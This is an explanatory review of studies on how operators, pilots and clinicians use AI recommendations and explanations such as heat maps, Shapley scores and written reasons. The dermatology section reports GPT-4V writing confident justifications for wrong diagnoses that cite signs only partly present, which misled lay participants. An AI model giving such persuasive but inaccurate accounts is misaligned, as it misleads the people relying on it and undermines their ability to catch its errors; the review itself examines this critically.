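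A list can also contain plans that no operator would use. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software, which could save operators from rejecting the same impractical idea every day.

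TenneT also takes part in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, including measures of workload and trust, but gives no results from trials with operators. The project also led to AINETUS, an open-source assistant for grid operators. According to LF Energy, an organisation for open-source energy software, AINETUS combines recommendations with explanations and estimates of uncertainty.

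### Thirty-two pilots and a crowded airport

Aviation offers better evidence of what operators do when the AI is wrong. The 2024 diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues put 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, one at a time, with a prototype on a tablet beside them. The tablet showed the surrounding airports on a map and in a table, with runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Each pilot used one of four versions, so there were eight pilots per version:

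- The baseline version showed the map and table in an emergency, without any AI.
- The recommendation version also marked up to three airports as the best choices and sorted the table accordingly. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- The continuous version never recommended an airport. It was available during normal flight as well, and it used the same highlights as hints about possible problems, such as a wet runway. In an emergency the hints changed to suit it. A crosswind of 16 knots, for example, might matter only after an engine failure.
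- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage pilots to reason backward and continuous hints to encourage them to reason forward. A pilot who reasons forward starts with the facts, works out the options and then decides, as many airlines train their pilots to do. A pilot who reasons backward starts with the recommended airport and looks for anything wrong with it.

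Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. First, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London. The system favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice meant to build some trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. Next, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system favoured Casablanca, which the researchers expected pilots to dislike because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose it too, so the agreement was not a sign of overreliance, though it might well have looked like one without this baseline group.

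In the third emergency, the system's recommendation had a hidden flaw. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg, and the system had no traffic data. The scenario was based on a real event in which Hanover ran out of space, and the four pilots consulted beforehand had raised the problem unprompted.

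The researchers counted a pilot as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. If a pilot considered traffic and said they would ask air traffic control, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of capacity.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Risk compared with baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 times (0.92 to 39) |
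| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 4 times (0.56 to 28) |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 times (0.39 to 23) |

The risk ratio for recommendations is 6/8 divided by 1/8, which is 6. Its interval is extremely wide and includes 1, which would mean no difference. The width comes from how heavily the ratio depends on the one pilot in the baseline group who overlooked the traffic. If two of the eight had overlooked it, the ratio would have been 3. A separate test, better suited to small groups, gives about a 2% probability of a gap at least this large in the expected direction if recommendations had no effect.

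Recommendations therefore probably increased overreliance, but we cannot tell from this study by how much. The differences between the three AI versions are even less certain. Applying the same test to 6 of 8 against 3 of 8 gives a probability of about 16%, so we cannot conclude that adding continuous hints halves the risk.

### Why a good explanation didn't help

The explanation for recommending Hanover looks good, but it couldn't reveal the recommendation's one flaw, which was traffic, because the system didn't include traffic at all. The highlights correctly showed which criteria each airport met, and pilots could check them against the weather reports and runway data on the same screen. A pilot reasoning backward from Hanover would therefore have found nothing wrong. Three of the eight pilots who received recommendations set them aside and thought about the problem independently first.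 Two of those three were the only pilots in the group to think of traffic.

The pilots with continuous hints had no recommendation to follow, yet half still made the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suspect the red highlights were the reason. Berlin was a sound alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, with braking conditions of "medium to good", and the system marked this in red. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same words without the colour and dismissed them in a short comment or didn't mention them. Many pilots with the AI versions also considered the runway fine but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made him look at Hanover.

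A display without a recommendation can still favor one option. If the software marks Berlin red and leaves Hanover unmarked, it has more or less recommended Hanover. The same could happen with GridOptions, which uses red and yellow to mark the loadings in each strategy. A threshold that is slightly too strict could discourage operators from choosing a good plan.

### Recommendations didn't save much time

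The pilots' decision times don't support choosing recommendations over continuous hints for speed. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than the baseline group, those with continuous hints 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. The differences between the three AI versions were small enough to be due to chance.

In the medical emergency, the most urgent of the three scenarios, recommendations alone were not clearly faster than the baseline. Pilots mostly checked only the nearest airport, which was quick without AI. The combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who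 had only the recommendation needed time to verify it. After the airport closure, which was not urgent, the versions took about equally long.

Timing began when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so these times exclude any preparation during normal flight. Excluding it is reasonable because time is short once an emergency begins. But preparation helps only if the emergency resembles what the pilot prepared for. In the engine failure, the aircraft had flown farther along its route by the time the pilots had secured the engine, and in the airport closure, most pilots had prepared instead for an emergency that required a quick landing.

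### How far the results carry over

The "AI" in this experiment was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It gave each airport points for every criterion, penalised unmet criteria heavily and added up the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with so many criteria, pilots would find the formula as hard to follow as a neural network. That may be true, but a formula like this behaves consistently, whereas a trained model can make strange mistakes on inputs that look ordinary. The experiment is informative about one kind of failure, in which the system lacks a relevant fact, and trained models can fail that way too.

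The pilots also flew alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots, and a colleague might have mentioned the traffic. All the evidence on overreliance comes from one decision by each pilot, made after two emergencies in which the system's advice had seemed good. That order probably made the pilots more trusting, although a system in service would also be right most of the time.

### What the pilots asked about

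In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's most useful feature was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version offered. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. As for highlights, all the pilots accepted them, but seven insisted that the highlights had to make sense.

Only three pilots wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account. For example, they asked whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for a technical failure. A designer could answer most of these questions with a few words in the column headings, without explaining the algorithm.

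The versions with recommendations let pilots change the system's criteria, and some learned about the system by doing so. If their preferred airport wasn't recommended, they relaxed a criterion they considered unimportant to see whether the airport would appear. One pilot reconsidered his choice after no change he tried made the system recommend his preferred airport. Other pilots suggested that the system should only mark airports as suitable or unsuitable, or hold back its recommendation until the pilot had decided.

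A general warning about what a system leaves out may not be enough, though. Before the first emergency, the researchers told every pilot that the AI ignored anything that wasn't in the table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still overlooked traffic, which wasn't in the table. A line next to the recommendation reading "Traffic at Hanover not checked" would have given them the same information when they needed it, but none of the four versions had one.

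## Showing what the model relied on: heat maps and feature scores

A feature attribution could not have warned the pilots about the traffic at Hanover, because it scores only the inputs that a model has. But it might show that a model is relying on the wrong inputs. If a model diagnoses heart failure from the marks of a portable scanner, the heat map should be brightest around those marks and not over the heart or lungs. The hope is that a clinician would see this, recognise the fault and disregard the advice.

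### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017, is one of the most popular methods for making heat maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, put its citations at more than 20,000. It works on neural networks that classify images. These networks pass an image through a series of layers, and the last layer that keeps track of position produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map has high values where the network detected a particular pattern. To explain a chest X-ray's score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes these steps:

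1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each value in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients within each feature map to get a single weight for that map. A large positive weight means that the pattern pushes the pneumonia score up.
3. It multiplies every feature map by its weight and adds the results together.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, so that only the areas that favour pneumonia remain.
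5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour, often with red for the highest values.

The heat at position (i, j) is max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)), where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight.

A Grad-CAM heat map is blurry. In one common type of network, an image 224 pixels wide is reduced to a seven-by-seven grid, so on a chest X-ray each cell covers several centimetres of the patient's chest. *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which presents a model for chest X-rays, warns that a Grad-CAM map shows only roughly where a finding is and does not outline it.

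A heat map also shows where the model found something but not what it found. If there is a red patch over the heart, the clinician has to guess whether the model responded to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker, which it may have learned to associate with heart failure.

### How Shapley values divide a score

For inputs such as wind speed or blood pressure, developers often use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. For a model, the method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

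Suppose a model gives a power line an overload score from 0 to 100. The score is 10 on a calm day with every line in service, 30 with high wind alone, 20 with an outage of a neighbouring line alone, and 80 with both. Today there is high wind and the neighbouring line is out, so the score is 80. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Wind adds | Outage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, then outage | 30 − 10 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
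| Outage, then wind | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 30 |

Wind alone adds 20 to the score, and the outage alone adds 10. Together they add another 40, which is most of the overload. The division is fair in the sense that the method splits this combined effect equally, so the Shapley values are 40 for wind and 30 for the outage. They add up to 70, the difference between today's score and the score of 10 with neither cause.

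But a grid operator needs to know what to do, and these scores are a poor guide to that. Wind has the higher score, but the operator can't change the wind. The operator may be able to restore the line, but would probably read its score of 30 to mean that this would lower the overload score from 80 to 50. The Shapley values are correct, but they don't show the most useful fact in the example, which is that restoring the line would lower the overload score to 30, because only the wind would remain.

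A better display would read "80 now, 30 with the line restored". This is a forecast of what restoring the line would do, not a feature attribution, and the operator could check it by simulating the line loads.

Shapley values also depend on the starting point the software compares today with. In a region where high wind is normal, a developer might choose an ordinary windy day. The comparison would then start at 30, with the wind scoring zero and the outage getting all 50 points. Neither choice is wrong, but an operator who doesn't know which one the developer made can't interpret the scores. Software also usually estimates the values rather than calculating them exactly, because even 20 inputs have more than a million combinations to consider.

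### Biased models and 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians recognise a faulty model, in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of such software transparent enough for clinicians to review.

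Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the study online. Each worked through up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. Participants saw two cases without AI, then six with it, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

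The advice came from a normal model in three of the six AI cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased in the other three. One such biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements.

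| AI advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times the 2.9 points by which the normal model raised it. Clinicians made three judgements per patient, so the biased models led to about one extra mistake for every three patients, while the normal model prevented about one for every 11 or 12. If these estimates hold, AI advice without heat maps would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about a fifth of it was biased in this way.

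Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may still help against bias, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave a substantial loss. With the normal model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heat maps than without, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had tried to make the faults easy to spot. When the model responded to age, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions, but that this was "surprisingly not the case". The faulty predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

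This may be partly because nearly 67% of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased, as the news site Healthcare Dive reported. Someone who doesn't expect this fault may assume that a strange highlight marks something too subtle for a human to see. To recognise the fault from the heat map, a clinician would have to work out that thin bones suggest old age and that the model had used age as a shortcut to pneumonia. They would not have to work this out if the explanation included a sentence such as "This prediction is based mainly on the patient's age".

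The participants were also fairly young (median age 34), and they were not radiologists, who might have read the heat maps better. An online survey has neither the pressures of a ward nor its safeguards, such as a colleague who disagrees.

Later studies haven't overturned the result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but had a less clear effect on their decisions. In one comparison, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, so most of the improvement came from the AI's answer. The reviewers call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile".

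### Controllers who preferred no explanation

The ARTIMATION project, a collaboration of French, Swedish and Italian institutions, tested explanations on air traffic controllers. Its AI was a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and varies and recombines them over and over. It scored each set by how long any conflicts lasted, how long the flight paths were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), compared three ways of presenting its recommendation:

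- The plain display showed the proposed flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between aircraft. The researchers called it the "black box" because it gave no explanation.
- The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict, based on all the flight paths that the algorithm had tried.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after waiting as long as possible.

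This heat map shows the consequences of different turns. Despite its name, it is not a feature attribution and is closer to the evidence that GridOptions gives grid operators for several options.

The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, and 10 students about to finish their training there. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic and studied one of the displays for up to a minute. Then they drew their own solution and filled in a questionnaire.

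All 11 experts preferred the plain display. They found it easier to understand, and it let them decide faster. Of the students, six preferred the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Some liked the heat map because it left them free to find a different route, for example around turbulence that the algorithm didn't know about. But participants warned that the coloured areas could cover important information on the radar.

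*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reported early results from nine of the experts, which help to explain the preference. The experts rated how well they understood why the algorithm had proposed its solution. The plain display and the heat map got the same average scores, 4.33 out of 5 for easy conflicts and 3.44 for hard ones. Experienced controllers could apparently see the reason in the traffic itself. They reported slightly more confidence with the heat map than with the plain display, 3.22 against 2.89, but were less keen to use it. One expert said controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Several objected to the red areas because red on their screens means they must act immediately.

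These tests measured controllers' opinions through questionnaires on understanding, agreement and trust, so the results don't show which display would best help controllers catch a bad recommendation. The controllers also had no other traffic to manage. The experts saw a use for the explanations in training and debriefing, when they would have time to study them.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, *Brain Informatics*, 2025), a follow-up, looked at expertise in more detail. It compared only the plain display and the heat map, apparently with the same 21 people. The researchers had recorded the participants' brain activity and estimated mental workload from the ratio of two kinds of brain wave. By this measure, workload was lower with the heat map for both experts and students, although the effect was small.

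Students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to affect their work more. But the heat map's effect did not differ significantly between the groups, which is a reason not to limit it to beginners.

The follow-up also found that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than without it. The 2024 paper had found the opposite using the same two questions, and the follow-up's summary of the interviews says the experts preferred the plain display. Until someone reconciles these results, it would be unwise to base a design on either. The lower workload is not necessarily a benefit either. The heat map may have made the situation clearer, or controllers may have examined the recommendation less carefully.

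Controllers were no more enthusiastic about feature scores, as their complaint about the take-off delay factors showed. A model may predict delays well from factors that controllers can't change, such as the hour of the day.

### Sensor scores in a mine, a pulp mill and a power plant

Operators in heavy industry have raised similar objections. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting tool with eight control-room operators at a copper producer and six at a pulp mill. The tool used a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on each plant's past sensor data. It forecast copper recovery at the copper plant and Kappa, a measure of pulp quality, at the mill. A grid on the dashboard showed how important each sensor was to the forecast. The tests took place on site but in a separate room, to avoid disturbing production.

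Most operators didn't understand the grid at first. Those who knew little about AI tended to read an important sensor as a cause, because they think of the plant as a chain of causes and effects. They were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A quantity that changes slowly is a good predictor of itself, as today's temperature is of tomorrow's, but this doesn't help an operator decide what to adjust. At the copper plant, the model also used inputs such as the day of the month, which the operators never work with and saw no reason to include.

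Even operators who understood the scores sometimes disagreed with them, and they couldn't find out why a sensor had received its score. Operators usually diagnose a problem by plotting several sensors together and looking for a familiar pattern, but the dashboard made them scroll from one sensor to the next and remember the values. The researchers concluded that feature importance alone was not enough.

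Some misunderstandings were more worrying. Several operators thought the model could adjust the process itself, but it only made forecasts. An operator who believes this might leave a problem uncorrected while waiting for the AI to fix it. Others thought the display of the model's past accuracy showed the limits they should keep the process within.

At the Boxberg power plant in Germany, however, operators rated sensor scores highest of all the explanations. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed five operators a dashboard at their training centre in September 2023 (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). Its neural network had learned to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. It reproduces unusual readings badly, so the size of each sensor's error shows where the readings depart from normal. A ring chart displayed each sensor's share of the total error, and clicking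 on a sensor showed its actual readings next to the ones the model expected.

The operators liked the ring chart because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to inspect the equipment. They also valued the comparison with expected readings, which their existing screens don't show directly. But younger staff might not recognise the coded sensor names, so the researchers added plain-language ones after the workshop.

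The evidence from Boxberg is thin because the dashboard ran on old data, each interview lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested whether the operators found faults faster or recognised false alarms. A plausible reason for the different reception is that operators at Boxberg wanted to know where to look, which a sensor's score showed fairly directly, while those at the mine and the mill wanted to know why the process was changing. Even there, the scores led operators to examine the high-importance sensors first, which was probably their most useful effect.

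### When highlights help

Müller found a similar pattern in a review of 68 experiments and interview studies on heat maps and other highlights for images. Many studies found no effect on performance, and some found harm. Highlights rarely helped people classify an image, even when the people were experts in medical or sonar images. They were more useful when the hard part was finding something in the image. Almost half of the studies reported no statistical analysis, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

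Some recent positive results come from radiology. In *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (2026), ten doctors looked for blood clots in brain scans, with and without an AI that marked suspicious places. A clot can appear as a slightly bright artery, which is easy to miss but can be recognised once someone points to it. With the AI, the doctors' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specialists improved from 0.71 to 0.83 and trainees from 0.73 to 0.80. Because the study compared using the AI with using no AI at all, some of the improvement could have come from the AI's verdict rather than its marks.

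*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the radiologists always read the scans first without heat maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from having already seen the same 912 images. A fairer test would show half of the images with heat maps first.

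A highlight that directs a search has to be in the right place. Müller cites an experiment on visual quality control in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none, and misplaced highlights reduced performance more than any other kind of AI error tested. A buyer should therefore ask how often the AI marks the correct spot, not just how often it gives the correct answer. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) found that the two figures were close for one commercial system, which flagged 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and 87.5% of the individual tumours.

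A misplaced highlight can give the reader some warning that the AI is wrong. For the mammography model in *LENS* (2026), the brightest point of the heat map fell on the abnormality in 86.5% of correct predictions but only 36.5% of incorrect ones. More than a third of the wrong predictions therefore came with a highlight in the right place, which would tend to reassure the reader. The reader would also have to know where the abnormality was to tell that a highlight had missed it, and finding the abnormality is much of what the AI was supposed to help with.

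Developers and hospital staff who check a model before it goes into service are better placed to use such warnings. In Müller's review, the most consistent benefits came from tasks where people had to determine whether a model was biased. The *JAMA* experiment, which seems to conflict with this finding, tested a different task. Its clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw three biased predictions each, while someone inspecting a model can look through hundreds of images for a pattern. Even people who saw that a model was biased did not always reject it completely.

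This kind of check also works for feature scores. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. A closer look at its inputs showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The prediction may be accurate at the hospital that supplied the records but could fail wherever priests visit patients for other reasons. A developer going through the list of important inputs could spot this problem in minutes, while a doctor with one patient might never notice it.

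A check of heat maps must include cases the model got wrong. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated 100 heat maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. Even so, 9% of the maps highlighted flaws in the image instead of the patient's anatomy. Those cases need a closer look before clinicians rely on the model, because it may have been right for a reason that won't hold at another hospital.

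## Explaining in words or by similar cases

A written reason can name a finding that a heat map only highlights, and similar past cases let a clinician compare the patient with others whose diagnosis is known. Operators are used to getting both from colleagues. But software produces them quite differently, and how it does so affects how much an operator can conclude from them.

### Finding similar cases

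Before an image classifier gives an answer, it turns the image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the model treats as alike have similar embeddings. To find similar cases, software compares the new image's embedding with that of every image in an archive and picks the closest.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, which is a·b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a new photograph of a skin lesion had the embedding (3, 4). A past photograph at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while one at (4, −3) would score 0, so the software would show the first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning.

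*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to explain an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions. For each photograph, the software retrieved three others from the training data that showed the condition the AI had predicted. Two were of patients with a similar skin tone, and one was of a patient with a different skin tone.

Because of that last rule, if the AI mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user sees three melanomas even if the closest matches in the archive are harmless moles. Without the rule, the search might return a mixture, which would be a useful warning.

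Similar cases show which images the model treats as alike, and they are real cases with a recorded diagnosis. But the user can't tell why the model matched them. It may have responded to the shape of the lesion or to the lighting in the photograph.

### Writing reasons for another model's answer

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could process images and text, to write explanations for the diagnoses made by their own model. They gave GPT-4V the photograph, the diagnosis and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis in a few bullet points and say nothing else. They didn't give it a heat map, an embedding or anything else from inside the diagnostic model. When the diagnosis was wrong, they used the same instruction, with no hint that there might be a mistake.

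GPT-4V therefore had to justify another model's diagnosis without information about how that model reached it. Such a justification can describe the patient's skin accurately and still reveal nothing about the model that made the diagnosis.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Such errors are hard to catch because a user who checks the photograph will usually find something that fits the description.

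The prompt was partly responsible, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the text sound more confident. A developer could instead ask for the evidence for and against several diagnoses, as Miller's evaluative AI would provide, or let the language model report that the diagnosis doesn't seem to fit the image. Neither change would make the text an accurate account of how the diagnostic model reached its diagnosis. Even a language model that explains its own answer may leave out what produced it.

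### Lay people followed the text, right or wrong

Xu and colleagues tested both forms of explanation in a large online experiment in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures come from the preprint. The lead author summarised the published results as a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for lay people given written reasons, which agrees with the preprint.

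In the first part, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the lesions in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the others added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar cases or written reasons. Some participants judged each photograph before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Others saw the AI's answer from the start.

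On their own, lay people were right 69.7% of the time, and with the AI they were right 75.8% of the time. The effect depended on whether the AI was right and on how it presented its answer:

| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 |
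| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was right on about five out of six photographs. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations could have done more harm than good.

The differences between written reasons and the bare prediction could each be due to chance, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But the gap between the two columns was significantly wider with written reasons than with the bare prediction, so lay people probably did follow the AI more closely when it gave reasons. For heat maps and similar cases, the gap wasn't significantly wider.

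Nearly all the improvement came from photographs of harmless moles. Across the four displays, the AI raised accuracy on moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to help them recognise cancers they would have missed.

Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poorly rated written reasons raised accuracy about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar cases, and 11 or 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps. Xu and colleagues suggest that a text is convincing because it offers a complete story, whereas the user has to interpret a heat map or compare photographs. A text that mentions an irregular border may also lead the reader to see one.

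Operators know far more about their work than these participants knew about skin. But a controller in training, or a grid operator facing a kind of failure they have never seen, may be closer to the lay participants than to an expert.

### Did the physicians resist bad advice?

The second part of the experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. They had a much harder task, which was to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. At least eight of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about roughly 9.5 of the 12 on average.

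Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar cases by 21.0 and written reasons by 17.7. Written reasons gave the smallest gain, but their 8.1-point shortfall against the prediction alone could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but it doesn't establish that adding explanations to the prediction reduced physicians' accuracy.

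The article also says that clinicians caught the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. Physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong, but it was only 11.5% unaided, so it had little room to fall. If the cases the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, copying every wrong answer would have lowered physicians' accuracy by only 11 or 12 percentage points. Lay people, who started at 69.7%, could have lost about six times as much.

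Accuracy also misses most of the ways bad advice could have influenced these physicians. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, and a physician first suggests ringworm. The AI then proposes eczema, with three convincing reasons, and the physician changes the answer to eczema. The physician has followed bad advice, but the score stays the same because both answers were wrong. To find out whether physicians resisted bad advice, researchers would have to count how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

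Xu and colleagues' better argument is that physicians were less deferential than 320 medical students who did the same task. They counted a participant as deferential if the AI was also right on every photograph the participant got right. The proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were statistically significant.

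This measure also mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A participant who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the two or three photographs it got wrong would count as deferential. The physicians may have followed the AI as often as the students did but recognised a few more conditions.

Clinicians with more to lose were less resilient in the *JAMA* experiment, where biased models clearly lowered their accuracy. Professional training may not protect operators from a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

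Physicians' confidence was also more closely correlated with their accuracy when they saw written reasons (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). A physician whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy knows when to refer a patient to a specialist. However, the correlation seems to compare different physicians with one another. If so, it shows that more confident physicians were right more often, but not that each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt.

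All participants worked only from photographs, without a medical history or a patient to examine. GPT-4V is also an old model. Newer models can describe images more accurately, so they should give fewer poor reasons, but they may also be better at making a wrong diagnosis sound right.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The experiment also tested whether it matters when the AI's answer appears. Participants who saw it from the start gave a diagnosis, and then the researchers hid the AI's answer and asked them to reconsider. Their final accuracy was within 0.5 points (lay people) and 2.0 points (physicians) of that of participants who gave a diagnosis before seeing it, and both differences were well within the range of chance.

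More participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. The proportion rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, for those with written reasons. None of these increases was statistically significant. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a rise of 19 points corresponds to only three or four people.

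Xu and colleagues nevertheless call this "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and Zewe passes on similar advice. The dermatology experiment adds only weak support for this advice, though the advice may well be good, since thinking independently first seemed to help pilots notice the traffic problem at Hanover.

### A chat about drone alerts

The writer of an explanation can have much better access to the model than GPT-4V had. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Several tools explained each alert. One calculated feature scores from Shapley values, another found the smallest change in the data that would have changed the verdict, and a third let users alter the data and see what happened.

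One group of participants used these tools through a dashboard. A second group typed questions into a chat, where the language model Llama 3.1 chose a tool, ran it and summarised the result in words. A third group saw the system's verdict with no explanation.

The 57 participants had to have experience with AI, but not with drones. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event and made a decision before and after using the display. The AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. The researchers chose alerts for which the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so participants had to look at the evidence.

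| Result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
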